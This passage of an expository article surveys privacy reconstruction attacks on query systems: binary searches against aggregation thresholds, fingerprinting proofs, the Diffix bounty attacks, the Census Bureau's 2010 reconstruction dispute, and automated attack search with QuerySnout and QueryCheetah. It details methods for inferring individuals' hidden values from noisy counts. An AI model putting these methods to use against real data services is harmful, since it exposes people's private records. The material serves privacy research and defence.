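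All these auditors have trouble with auxiliary information. If Bob asks for the combined salary of himself and Jane, an auditor that isn't told who is asking treats both salaries as unknown, but Bob can subtract his own salary from the total to get Jane's.

### Thresholds leak in the same way

A minimum aggregation threshold can have the same flaw as the obvious auditor, because the service may consult the hidden data to decide what to withhold. Suppose it withholds any count of fewer than 10 buyers and adds so much noise to the other counts that the querier ignores them. The querier can still tell whether a count is below 10 by whether an answer arrives.

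An agent can put 10,000 people in a fixed order and ask about the first 5,000. If it gets an answer, it asks about the first 2,500; if not, it asks about the first 7,500. If it keeps halving the range, it finds the exact point where answers begin in about 14 queries. A fixed script that used the same kind of groups would need nearly 10,000 queries to be sure of finding that point. Adaptivity helps far more here than with exact counts because the agent learns only a yes or no from each query.

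The group that ends just before that point contains exactly nine buyers. If Jane comes later in the line, the querier adds her to the group and runs the query, which returns an answer only if she bought the product. Testing each further person takes one more query.

Adding more noise to the released counts does not stop this attack, because the service compares the exact count with the threshold. Comparing a noisy count instead would make the cutoff uncertain. The attack also fails if the threshold applies to the number of people in the group, whether or not they bought anything, and the querier already knows who is in the group.

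### Questions aimed at the service's own errors

The strongest theoretical results on adaptivity concern services that try to protect records with large, carefully chosen errors. One example is the service described earlier, which secretly discards a random half of its table but still answers fixed queries with small errors.

A querier that chooses each query after seeing the last answer can make the service's answers badly wrong. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 people bought a product, and the service counts only half the records and doubles the result. The querier first sends a fixed list of about 10,000 queries and solves for how much each person contributes to the answers. Buyers whose records the service kept contribute 2, and everyone else contributes 0, so the querier can identify the roughly 2,500 buyers who were kept. It then asks how many of those people bought the product. The true answer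 is about 2,500, but the service returns about 5,000.

A list written beforehand could include that last question only by luck, since it depends on which records the service happened to keep.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) studies the general version of this problem. A service holds a random sample of records from a larger population, and its answer is accurate if it is close to the true share in the whole population. If the queries are fixed before anyone draws the sample, the service can report the share in the sample. For a sample of 10,000 records, the chance that one such answer is off by more than 5 percentage points is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 in 10²². Even with 10¹⁹ fixed queries, the chance that any answer is off by that much is below 1 percent.

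Accuracy of this kind says nothing about privacy, of course, since exact averages can expose the whole sample.

The calculation no longer holds when queries can depend on earlier answers, because the querier can use those answers to find questions on which the sample is unusual. With n records, a service can still answer roughly n² adaptive queries by adding noise under differential privacy, according to a result of Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and others that Hardt and Ullman cite. For 10,000 records, that is on the order of 100 million queries, ignoring constants, compared with 10¹⁹ when the queries are fixed in advance.

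Hardt and Ullman proved that no computationally efficient service holding n records can stay accurate for much more than n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to a constant times n², which is close to the number that known methods can answer. In both proofs, the querier first works out which records the service holds, which is itself a reconstruction attack.

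### How interactive fingerprinting finds the records

The method comes from anti-piracy work. A company that streams a television series can put a different pattern of marks in each subscriber's copy, then compare pirated episodes with the patterns. When it identifies a pirate, it cancels that subscription and keeps checking for pirated episodes until the piracy stops. In the attack on a query system, the records in the table correspond to the pirates, and the service's answers to the pirated episodes.

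In Steinke and Ullman's privacy version, the querier has a list of 2n candidate records, and the service holds a random half of them. The querier repeats these steps:

1. Pick a number p between 0 and 1. Give each candidate a mark of +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.
2. Ask for the average mark of the records in the table, and round the answer to +1 or −1.
3. Multiply the rounded answer by √((1 − p)/p) for candidates marked +1 and by −√(p/(1 − p)) for those marked −1, and add the result to each candidate's score. Rarer marks therefore count for more.
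4. When a candidate's score passes a set limit, conclude that the record is in the table and give it a mark of 0 in every later query.

If a candidate is not in the table, the service's answer doesn't depend on that candidate's mark, so each round changes the candidate's score by a random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. After k rounds, the score is usually no more than a few times √k from zero.

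For records in the table, the service cannot avoid some correlation. If every record has a mark of +1, an accurate answer must round to +1, and if every record has −1, it must round to −1. Let f(p) be the average rounded answer for a given p. It has to climb from −1 at p = 0 to +1 at p = 1, and it can climb only if the answers depend on the marks of the records in the table. In one round, the scores of all those records together rise on average by

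√(p(1 − p)) × f′(p),

where f′ is the slope of f. The querier picks p with a probability density of 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), which favours values near 0 and 1. The square roots cancel, and the average gain per round is (f(1) − f(0))/π = 2/π, or about 0.64, however the service computes its answers. (The full proof keeps p slightly away from 0 and 1 and adds rounds in which everyone gets the same mark, so that the attack still works when the service answers almost half of the queries wrongly.)

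If the n records share that gain evenly, each score grows to about 0.64k/n after k rounds, while chance alone produces scores of around √k. The gain per record exceeds the chance scores only when k reaches a constant multiple of n², which is why n² appears in the theorem.

Step 4, the only adaptive step, gives a record a mark of 0 once the querier has found it, so the service has to base later answers on the other records. Without this step, a service that is allowed large errors could base most of its answers on one record's mark, and the querier would find that record quickly but might never find the others. Hardt and Ullman's earlier attack recovered one record at a time with about n² queries each, for n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's attack keeps a running score for every record throughout, so it needs only about n² queries to recover nearly the whole table.

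The attack reveals which candidates are in the table, and it could also recover hidden values. The querier would list two candidates for each person, such as "Jane, bought" and "Jane, did not buy", and find out which one the service holds.

### What the n² limit depends on

The service can read each query, so it could see the marks of candidates whose records it doesn't hold. A service designed to defeat the attack could use those marks to make outsiders look like members. To prevent this, the querier encrypts each candidate's mark with a key that is part of that candidate's record, so the service can read only the marks of records it holds.

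This limit requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and which cryptographers commonly assume exist. It also requires a service with limited computing time. Hardt and Ullman cite an algorithm that can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time is exponential in the length of a record. The records must also be long enough to hold a key. If only a few different records are possible, a large sample looks almost exactly like the population, and the service can answer every query accurately. When records are about n² bits long, the limit applies even to a service with unlimited computing power.

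Hardt and Ullman note that their proof needs no encryption when the service evaluates queries only on its own records. A clean room does this when it counts matching rows in a customer table and adds noise.

The proof's assumptions about the querier are harder to meet in practice. In the proof, the querier writes the candidate records itself and can mark each one separately. A real querier would need attributes that distinguish people and a service that accepts arbitrary groups.

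The accuracy condition is also strict. The privacy theorem assumes that, for more than half of the queries, the average mark is off by at most 0.001. For a table of 10,000 people, this means the total is off by at most 10. That is well below √n, which is 100 here, and less demanding fixed attacks already work at that accuracy. The allowed error exceeds √n only for tables of more than a million people. The theorem needs such small errors because the querier aims to find nearly everyone. As it removes the records it has found, it has to scale up the answers about the remaining ones, which multiplies the errors by up to 500. A querier that aimed to find only half of the table could tolerate much larger errors.

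Even small tables require many queries. By the rough calculation above, separating members from outsiders by four standard deviations takes about 400,000 queries for a table of 100 people. The formula in Steinke and Ullman's proof gives about 50 billion. The theorem is therefore much better evidence about what a service cannot promise than about what an agent could currently do.

If a service only adds fresh, independent noise to every count, an agent could get the same result without adapting its queries to earlier answers. Suppose a table covers n = 10,000 people and the noise has a standard deviation of 500, or 5 percent of the table. A script could write 25 million queries (n²/4) in advance, and the error in each value recovered from the answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Rounding would then give the right value for more than 99 percent of people.

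## Reconstructions carried out on real data: Diffix and the 2010 US census

The proofs assume a querier who can pick almost any group of people, which a real service may not allow. Two well-documented cases show how much of the theory applies to real data. Researchers attacked Diffix, a commercial query system, and had to find a way to pick the groups. The US Census Bureau attacked its own published tables, so nobody had chosen the queries for an attack.

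### How Diffix protected its answers

Diffix, the product of a startup called Aircloak, sat between analysts and a database. Analysts could send as many queries as they liked in a restricted form of SQL, and Diffix returned noisy answers. Aircloak advertised it as an off-the-shelf way to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, present the design as the product of an arms race. Exact answers allow differencing attacks, so the service adds noise. If the noise is fresh each time, the querier repeats the query and averages the answers, so the service gives a repeated query the same noise. The querier then asks the same question in different words, and the service needs another defence. (Cohen and Schutzman each took part in one of the attacks on Diffix described below.)

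Diffix had three kinds of defence. It rejected many SQL operations, including most ways of combining tables. It withheld counts that covered very few people and flattened extreme values. It also added noise in layers. One layer depended on the records a query selected, so two differently worded queries about the same people received the same error from that layer. The other layers depended on the query's text, and each additional condition in the query added a layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1.

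This last rule added a lot of noise to the count for a random group if the querier listed its members one by one. For a random half of 10,000 people, Diffix added 5,000 layers of noise, one for each name. The variances of independent layers add up, so the combined standard deviation was √5,000, or about 71. Noise that grows like √n is enough to defeat the efficient attacks, so to reconstruct the records, a querier had to describe a random-looking group in very few conditions.

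### The loan records

Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered researchers prizes of up to $5,000 for breaking Diffix. It let them query five datasets through Diffix and gave them complete copies of the data, which they could use as auxiliary information. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) report what they believe was the first successful linear reconstruction from a commercial system built to protect the data behind it.

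Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. Each row had a client number and a letter from A to D for the loan's status. They set out to learn which clients had status C.

Cohen and Nissim selected clients with a formula rather than a list. Each query did arithmetic on every client number and included the client only if a particular digit of the result met a condition. The arithmetic had nothing to do with loans and picked clients in a seemingly random pattern, much like a hash function. Diffix treated the formula as one condition however many clients it picked, so it added little noise. Cohen and Nissim obtained 3,500 different groups by changing the constants in the formula.

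Cohen and Nissim began with the client numbers from 2,000 to 3,000, a range that contained 73 loans. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each count. They fed these counts to LP decoding, which finds the list with the smallest total misfit. They repeated this for ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans. In the last range, they looked for status A instead of C. Each range took 3,500 queries. The method recovered all 455 values in the four ranges.

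Cohen and Nissim had to know beforehand which client numbers appeared in each range. The review *Anonymization* describes a similar requirement as an important limitation of reconstruction from published statistics, where the attacker typically has to know everyone's full record except for one attribute. The Diffix attack required much less than a full record, but an outsider would not normally have a list of client numbers. A business partner, the kind of user clean rooms are meant for, might have one.

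A simulation by Cohen and Nissim suggested that a querier might not even need the list. They took a range of 100 possible client numbers, 12 of which belonged to clients, and simulated Diffix's answers to 3,500 queries without the condition on loan status. LP decoding found 11 of the 12 clients and did not mistake any of the 88 unused numbers for clients. Cohen and Nissim had used exact counts to pick an unusually full range, which reduced the number of withheld answers, but they thought a querier could find such a range through Diffix itself.

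### What the noise cost the querier

Cohen and Nissim used more queries than they needed. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise (σ = 4), average accuracy passed 95 percent at 1,150 queries and 99 percent at 2,050. Each linear program took under 4 seconds to solve on a personal laptop. Table size had little effect on accuracy.

These numbers agree well with a simple calculation. At best, k queries on random groups leave an error of about 2σ/√k in each recovered value, the same as Dwork and Yekhanin's half-table groups. When the noise is normally distributed, LP decoding needs about 57 percent more answers for the same precision. For σ = 4, this predicts that rounding gives the right value for about 95 percent of people after 1,150 queries and 99 percent after 2,050. The formula doesn't include the number of people, but it holds only if there are several times as many queries as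 people. It also implies that doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries needed, which doesn't help the service much if queries are unlimited.

The reconstruction took few queries compared with the obvious way to defeat noise, which is to repeat a differencing attack and average the results. Suppose a service adds fresh noise with σ = 4 to every count. The difference between a count with Jane and one without her has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7, while Jane's value changes it by only 1. Averaging m such pairs reduces the standard deviation to 5.7/√m. To be right 95 percent of the time, the querier needs a standard deviation of about 0.3, which takes about 350 pairs, or 700 queries.

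At that rate, 100 people would take 70,000 queries, about 60 times as many as LP decoding needed for the same accuracy. The querier can reduce this by measuring the total once, very precisely, and reusing it for everyone, but each person still takes at least 170 queries. LP decoding took 11 to 12 per person, because each of its counts covers about half of the people and every answer helps estimate the values for all 100. In an averaging attack, the queries that leave out Jane reveal nothing about who else bought the product.

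Diffix's designers had blocked the standard attack on one person, which is to repeat a query and average the answers, by not adding fresh noise each time. With fresh noise, averaging would have taken 700 queries to target Jane alone. The designers left open an attack that took 1,150 queries and targeted 100 people.

The simulations also show why Cohen and Nissim preferred LP decoding to Dinur and Nissim's original linear program, which sets a fixed limit on the errors. With a limit of 2.5σ and 1,850 queries, half of the runs had no solution. A looser limit avoided this but made the recovered list less accurate.

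### The second attack and the price of the fixes

Aircloak responded by tagging columns in which most values are unique to one person, such as client numbers, and blocking queries that apply mathematical functions to them.

*Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes how Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around this fix in a second bounty programme in the summer of 2020. They attacked a table of taxi rides that included the latitude of each pickup to six decimal places. So many rides had a recorded latitude of zero that Diffix did not classify the column as identifying. But they used trip distance to narrow the table to about 450 rides, each with a different latitude. The last few digits of a latitude are close to random, so arithmetic on them could pick random-looking groups, as arithmetic on client numbers had.

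The attack determined with more than 95 percent accuracy whether a passenger had paid by card or in cash. The three researchers also asked for the total number of passengers in each group, and from these sums they recovered the exact number for more than 75 percent of rides. For a column of social security numbers, they asked for the sum of the first digits, then of the second digits, and so on, and solved for one digit at a time. They recovered about 90 percent of the numbers in full.

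If 70 percent of rides had one passenger, 75 percent accuracy would be only a small improvement on guessing one passenger for every ride. A nine-digit number is very unlikely to be guessed correctly, so nearly all of the success with social security numbers came from Diffix's answers.

After this attack, Aircloak banned arithmetic inside functions that round numbers or sort them into bands. The ban also restricted honest analysts, who could no longer, for example, convert trip distances from miles to kilometres and round the result in one expression. It blocked this way of building random groups, but the post warned that queriers might find others.

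Both fixes narrowed the query language but did not limit how many answers a querier could collect. The protection therefore depended on Aircloak having found every formula that could split a table arbitrarily. An AI agent could search for such formulas by trial and error.

### Tables that nobody designed for an attack

Aircloak could decide which queries to accept, but a statistical office publishes its tables once, for everyone, and can't take them back. *Anonymization* describes the Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 data as the only known successful linear reconstruction from real statistics that the attacker had not chosen.

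Abowd, Adams and colleagues, who all worked for the Census Bureau or its contractors at the time of the research, give the full account in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). The census covered 308.7 million people in 6.2 million inhabited blocks, the smallest areas for which the Bureau publishes figures. Some blocks had a single resident. The Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics, most for individual blocks.

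Before making its tables, the Census Bureau swapped some households with others in different places. It still considered the swapped file confidential. It released individual records for only a 10 percent sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It did not apply these limits to its tables because it assumed that combining people into totals protected them enough.

The attack used 34 sets of tables on sex, age, race and ethnicity. They contain about 5 billion independent numbers for inhabited areas, or 16 per resident. Every number is a sum over the records, so the tables form a system of linear equations with whole-number unknowns. For each area, the researchers used commercial optimisation software to find a set of records that fitted all the tables.

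A block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, illustrates the method. The table of sex by age has three women aged 55 to 59. Separate tables by race have one White woman and two Black women in that age group, and another table has no Hispanic residents. Combining these tables reconstructs the three women's records, although no single table contains them. The other 13 records can be reconstructed the same way.

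Several sets of records can sometimes fit the same tables, so Abowd and colleagues calculated, for each block, the largest share of records on which two such sets could differ. The share was zero for 70 percent of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents. In those blocks, the reconstruction must match the swapped file exactly when ages are put in 38 groups (single years up to 21, then bands of two to five years for most ages). Anyone can repeat this calculation from public data, so an attacker would know which blocks are certain to match. An earlier version that used 32 sets of tables had determined 83 million records exactly, and adding two sets on race raised the total by 14 million.

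That certainty applies to the swapped file. Nationally, 96.4 percent of the file's records match the census responses when ages are grouped, but only 74.0 percent do in blocks with fewer than ten people. An attacker can therefore recover a record with certainty and still be wrong about the person who lives at the address.

Over the whole population, 91.9 percent of the reconstructed records matched a real response on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. With exact ages, the match rate was 46.6 percent.

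### How many matches chance would produce

The dispute began over a figure of about 46 percent, because the Bureau had published an early version of it without most of the other results. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had not compared the figure with random guessing.

They made that comparison by simulating 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes, ages and sexes. Randomly drawn combinations of age and sex matched someone in a given block 52.6 percent of the time. They then assumed that everyone in a block had the most common race and ethnicity there, which is correct for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two percentages gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's 46.48 percent.

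Large blocks explain much of this. The average person lived in a block of about 250 people, where a random combination of age and sex had a match 75.8 percent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper also found that the Bureau's match rate rose with block size, although reconstruction ought to work best in small blocks. They concluded that most of the matches would have occurred by chance.

Abowd and colleagues dispute how the simulation counts matches. Suppose a block has one 30-year-old man, and ten random guesses are all "man, 30". The simulation counts ten matches, because it counts every guess that fits someone on the block. The Bureau's method pairs each real person with at most one reconstructed record, so it would count one.

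The choice of exact age matters more. Most block tables give ages in bands, often of five years, so an attacker who has the correct band still has to guess the year and is right about one time in five. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves use this point to explain why the match rate was only about 20 percent in blocks with fewer than ten people. But if the missing year explains the errors, the reconstruction had nearly everything else right. Later figures support this. When ages are grouped, 74.0 percent of reconstructed records in these blocks match a real response, the same share as in the swapped file, so the remaining errors came from swapping. Random guesses of age and sex found a match in only 2.6 percent of cases in such blocks.

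So the 46 percent figure was poor evidence for either side. It combined columns that the tables determine completely with exact age in years, which they often don't determine. It also pooled small blocks, where hardly any guess matches a resident, with large blocks, where nearly any guess does. The two sides disagree more about how dangerous reconstruction is than about what the tables reveal. Ruggles and Van Riper accept that someone can rearrange the main table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy. They doubt that anyone would bother, since an intruder could find most of what the census asks about in voter or property records.

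### People who differ from their neighbours

The Bureau also tested whether an attacker could link the reconstructed records to names. It used names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that it had bought from four commercial vendors around 2010. It matched people in this data to reconstructed records by block, sex and age, then attached the reconstructed race and ethnicity to each name. It counted a result as correct only if the named person appeared in the census with all the same details.

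The attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 166 million people and was correct for 68 million of them, or 41.2 percent. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each person's block would have been correct for 76 million. Paul Francis, lead author of a paper on Diffix's design, makes a similar argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. He calls his own prediction from the majority race a "non-attack" because it relies on the kind of inference that census data is meant to support.

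Abowd and colleagues separate this kind of inference from a leak by asking what an attacker could have learned if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents identified as White in 2020, so a guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right whether or not that resident filled in the form. The resident's response leaks only if the tables allow a better guess than they would have without it.

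The difference is clearest for people who are the only ones of their sex and age group in their block and don't share its majority race and ethnicity. If such a person's record were missing, the tables would contain no one of that sex and age group in the block to link to. The table below compares the attack with guessing for everyone and for such people in fully determined blocks.

| Source of the race and ethnicity | Correct, everyone linked | Correct, unique people who differ from the block's majority |
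|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 20.9% |
| The confidential responses themselves | 49.4% | 100.0% |

The last row gives the best possible result with those names and addresses. Even the true records reach only 49.4 percent for everyone, because the commercial data often had the wrong address or age.

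In the last column, the attack linked 587,000 people, 560,000 of them correctly. When the researchers replaced the commercial data with accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, the attack linked 2.4 million people of this kind, 95.2 percent of them correctly.

The 3.3 percent in the table is a weak baseline, since guessing the majority is bound to fail for people selected for not belonging to it. The proportional guess is a fairer comparison, and the attack still beats it by more than 70 percentage points. The researchers used the confidential responses to decide who belonged in this group, so an outsider could not draw up exactly the same list. An outsider could, however, use the reconstructed records to see which residents seem to differ from their neighbours.

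The attack barely matched guessing over the whole population, but it exposed more than nine in ten of the people for whom guessing fails. A data provider that reported only the average result would miss this harm.

The Bureau then ran the same attack on its 2010 data protected in other ways. With 5 percent of housing units swapped, the attack was right for 98.2 percent of the people it linked in this group. With half swapped, it was right for 76.4 percent. With the differential privacy system that the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census, which adds noise to the data, it was right for 21.7 percent, about the same as a proportional guess.

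The Bureau also considered withholding small counts, as it had done in 1980 and as clean rooms do with a minimum aggregation threshold. The 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7 percent of the block-level tables used to draw voting districts. They still would not have guaranteed protection against reconstruction, because they did not withhold the other counts an attacker could use to work out the missing ones.

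### Knowing which records are right

An attacker with a list that is 90 percent correct may not know which 10 percent is wrong. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the census tables and that each attaches different identities to the records. He wrote that claims of confirmed re-identification are suspect without proof that the reconstruction is unique. Abowd and colleagues proved uniqueness for the records of 97 million people, with ages in groups. They did not prove it for the other records, but they showed that no more than 20.1 percent of all records can differ from the swapped file.

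Keller and Abowd (2023), who both worked for the Census Bureau, replied to the critics more generally in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*. They argued that requiring an attacker to recover every record is an unrealistic standard, because recovering some of them with confidence is harmful enough. They relied mainly on a new method that ranks records by how likely they are to be correct, and did not run their own chance simulation.

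*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) introduced that method. The program starts with a random table and adjusts it step by step until its statistics are close to the published ones. It allows fractional values, as linear programming does, and rounds them at the end. Each run can produce a different result because the starting table and several later steps are random. The program repeats this process many times and ranks records by how often they appear.

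Suppose ten tables fit the published statistics and all are equally likely. A record that appears in all ten is certainly real, and one that appears in two has a 20 percent chance of being real. If each run of the program picked one of these tables at random, the share of runs that produced a given record would approach the probability that the record is real. The program isn't guaranteed to pick each table equally often, so these shares are used to rank the records and are not reliable probabilities. In the experiments, records ranked near the top were more likely to be in the hidden table. The researchers ran everything on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card.

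*An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) criticizes the ranking and reports tests in which the ranking could not guide an attacker to the right person or reveal a hidden attribute. One possible reason is that the method counts a record as correct if anyone in the table has that combination of attributes. A common combination is likely to appear in every run, and it may fit many people without revealing anything about any one of them.

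Other researchers have since looked for facts that are certain even when most of the table is unknown. *Research highlights*, by the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, describes an attack by Terrance Liu and others called Generate-then-Verify. The attack lists claims such as "this block has exactly one 70-year-old" and uses integer programming to check whether each claim holds in every table that fits the statistics. An agent could run the same check partway through an attack and stop once the answers prove Jane's value, even if thousands of other records remain undetermined.

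### What could be guessed without the answers

Dick and colleagues also built the most careful set of baselines in this dispute, to test whether their method recovered particular records or only produced typical ones. They drew records at random from the whole country's population, then from the right state, county, census tract (an area made up of many blocks) and block. Each step represents an attacker who knows more about the people but hasn't seen the statistics under attack.

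Starting from random tables, their method recovered more records than every baseline except the most local ones. When they started it from a baseline sample, which gave the attacker the same background knowledge as the baseline, it consistently beat even the most local one. The improvement must come from the statistics, since nothing else had changed. These tests used synthetic census records released by the Bureau and data from a more detailed household survey, so they are not direct evidence about the confidential 2010 file.

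A clean room needs the same comparison, particularly if an AI agent is querying it. A language model has already learned a great deal about what people of a certain age in a certain place tend to buy, and a retailer's partner may also have given the agent a customer file. If the agent correctly names 90 percent of the buyers, some of those correct answers may come from its training or the customer file rather than from the clean room.

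To find out, the tester could give the agent the same background facts and have it guess without sending any queries. Comparing its guesses with and without the answers shows how much it gains from them as a whole, including ordinary facts about the population that the data provider may be happy to share. To measure what Jane's own record reveals, the tester would run the agent again on answers computed without it. If the agent does as well as it did with her record included, the record made no difference to what it could learn about her. The tester should also report results separately for unusual customers, since the census figures show how easily an average can hide them.

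## Programs that search for attacks by themselves

People found the weak points in Diffix described so far, and computers only solved for the records afterwards.

An attack on a query system consists of a set of queries and a rule for turning the answers into a conclusion about someone. For Jane's salary, the queries were two sums and the rule was subtraction. Between 2018 and 2024, a research group based mostly at Imperial College London automated a little of the work of designing attacks, and then nearly all of it, without using language models. Their programs carry out attribute inference attacks on hidden yes/no values.

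### Noise that reveals who was counted

The earliest of these attacks was largely manual. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that Diffix's noise could reveal private information about a person. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), a paper by Diffix's designers, static noise layers, which depend only on a query's wording, defend against averaging, and dynamic noise layers, which also depend on the people selected, defend against differencing. But dynamic noise also shows whether two queries selected the same people.

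Suppose a querier knows five facts about Jane, including her age, that together fit nobody else, and wants to know whether she bought a product. The querier counts the non-buyers who share the other four facts, then repeats the count but excludes everyone of Jane's age. Only Jane could be in the first group and not in the second, so the counts differ by one if she didn't buy the product and match if she did.

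If Jane bought the product, she is in neither group, so the two groups are identical. Most of the noise is then identical too, and it cancels when the querier subtracts one answer from the other. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If Jane did not buy the product, the groups differ by one person, all the dynamic noise changes, and the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of about 3.5. A difference of 6 would therefore be strong evidence that she did not buy it, although her record changes the count by only 1.

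The querier can leave out each of the five facts in turn and count both buyers and non-buyers, which gives ten such differences from 20 queries. The querier then uses a statistical test to judge which of the two cases fits the differences better. Gadotti and colleagues tried this on their own implementation of Diffix. The attack was right about 90 percent of the time on an artificial table designed to suit it. On four more realistic datasets, it was right for only 64.0 to 68.8 percent of the people whom the known facts singled out, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Diffix withheld many of the answers the attack needed, because they covered groups that were too small.

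Their improved version adds redundant conditions. If a query already selects only 37-year-olds, adding "and not aged 15" removes nobody but adds new noise. The querier runs the same pair of queries ten times, each time with a different redundant condition. The new noise cancels within each pair if Jane is in neither group, so the difference stays the same apart from rounding. If she is in one of them, the difference varies from pair to pair.

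This version inferred the hidden value correctly for 87.0 to 97.0 percent of all the people tested in the four datasets. It took a median of 304 queries per person because the program tried different combinations of known facts until one passed its checks. A version that used at most 32 queries attacked 55.4 percent of the people and was right about 91.7 percent of those. The full attack worked equally well when the researchers replaced the hidden values in one dataset with random ones, so it was not simply guessing from the known facts.

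The program chose which facts to use, but people had noticed the flaw in the noise, set the form of the queries and picked the statistical test.

### An evolutionary search over sets of queries

Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022) automated those steps as well. Their program, QuerySnout, receives no explanation of how the query system protects its data. It sends queries to copies of the system and learns from the answers.

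In the experiments, the querier knew five attributes of the target and wanted a sixth. A query could require each attribute to equal the target's value, require it to differ, or ignore it. That allows 3⁶ = 729 different queries, but an attack consists of 100 of them, possibly with repeats, and there are about 10¹³¹ such sets. QuerySnout searches them as follows:

1. Draw thousands of simulated tables from data that resembles the real table. Add the target's known attributes to each one and decide the hidden value by a coin toss. Put each table behind its own copy of the query system, with its own secret seed for the noise.
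2. Make up 100 sets of 100 random queries and run them on all the copies.
3. For each set, train a classifier to predict the target's hidden value from the 100 answers. This is possible because the program knows the value in every simulated table.
4. Score each set by how often its classifier is right, using the lower of its accuracies on the training tables and on separate tables.
5. Keep the best sets. Fill the remaining places with altered copies of existing sets, favouring those with high scores, and return to step 3. Stop after 200 rounds at most.

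The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each answer by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total is high enough. If two queries differ only by the target, training tends to give them weights of opposite sign, which in effect subtracts one answer from the other. A weighted sum does not measure how widely answers scatter, so the classifier cannot use the extra noise that the manual attack detects. Creţu and colleagues also tried a small neural network, which could in principle have used that noise, but it was slower and no more accurate.

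Many known attacks depend on pairs of nearly identical queries, so QuerySnout often duplicates a query and changes one copy slightly. This mattered more than any other way it alters a set of queries.

Creţu and colleagues tested QuerySnout on two sets of US census data, called Adult and Census, and on data about car insurance customers, called Insurance. They randomised the hidden value, so guessing would be right half the time. QuerySnout was right 78 to 80 percent of the time against their implementation of Diffix. They also tested it against a simplified version of TableBuilder, a query system of the Australian Bureau of Statistics that adds a whole number between −2 and 2 to each count. QuerySnout was right about 85 percent of the time on all three datasets in that test, while the better of two published manual attacks was right 57 to 78 percent of the time.

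### Improving a single set

QuerySnout takes hours to prepare an attack on one person, mainly because it keeps 100 candidate sets and scores them all in every round. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) keeps the simulated tables and the classifier but replaces the evolutionary search with a simpler one.

QueryCheetah starts with one random set of 100 queries. It trains the classifier, replaces the query with the smallest weight with a new random one, and trains again. After 5,000 steps, it returns the best set it found. Each step takes about 1/450 as long as one of QuerySnout's rounds. QueryCheetah needs 25 times as many steps as QuerySnout needs rounds, so it is 18 times faster overall.

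The extra speed allowed Stevanoski and colleagues to search a richer query language, with ranges ("between 40 and 41 hours a week"), lists of values, and values other than the target's own. This raises the number of possible sets of queries to about 10⁷⁵², so QueryCheetah searches in stages. It starts with simple queries, tries each extension of the language separately, keeps the most useful one, and builds on the best set found so far.

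The table gives the accuracy of these attacks on Diffix, averaged over five runs with 100 targets each. Both programs sent 100 queries per target. The last two rows cover the defences that Diffix's designers added after earlier attacks.

| Attack | Adult | Census | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual attack without redundant conditions | 76.3% | 76.9% | 73.0% |
| QuerySnout | 77.8% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
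| QueryCheetah, simple queries | 80.3% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| QueryCheetah, richer queries | 80.9% | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| The same richer queries, sent after the new defences | 72.2% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| Richer queries from a new search against those defences | 75.8% | 75.9% | 84.1% |

The comparison with human work favors the programs, because neither paper includes the manual attack that uses redundant conditions. Both leave it out on the grounds that writing such conditions takes knowledge of the subject. That attack had been right for 87.0 percent of people in Adult and 91.6 percent in Census. Those figures don't prove that people still do better, since they came from different tests, in which the querier knew 10 and 40 attributes instead of five. But they show that 80 percent is not an upper limit on what a querier can learn from Diffix.

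An average of 80 percent also doesn't show how much accuracy varies from person to person. When Stevanoski and colleagues ran QueryCheetah on everyone in the three datasets whose combination of five known attributes was unique, its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Testing a few dozen customers could easily miss the most exposed ones.

### What the programs found

Both programs rediscovered differencing. In one attack on the Adult data, QueryCheetah counted the people of a certain race who worked 40 hours a week and had a particular income status. It also counted the same group excluding people born in the target's country of birth. With simple queries, about 71 of QueryCheetah's 100 queries belonged to such pairs, compared with 29 of QuerySnout's. These pairs produced almost all of QueryCheetah's accuracy.

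With the richer language, only 27 of the 100 queries had exactly this form. Using those queries alone, the attack was right 67.3 percent of the time, which gave it a little over half of the full attack's advantage over guessing. Most of the rest came from looser versions of the same idea. For example, QueryCheetah replaced "40 hours a week" with "between 40 and 41". This may select the same people, but Diffix treats it as a different condition and adds different noise. The change works much like adding a redundant condition, and the program found it without being given the trick.

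### Attacking the repaired system

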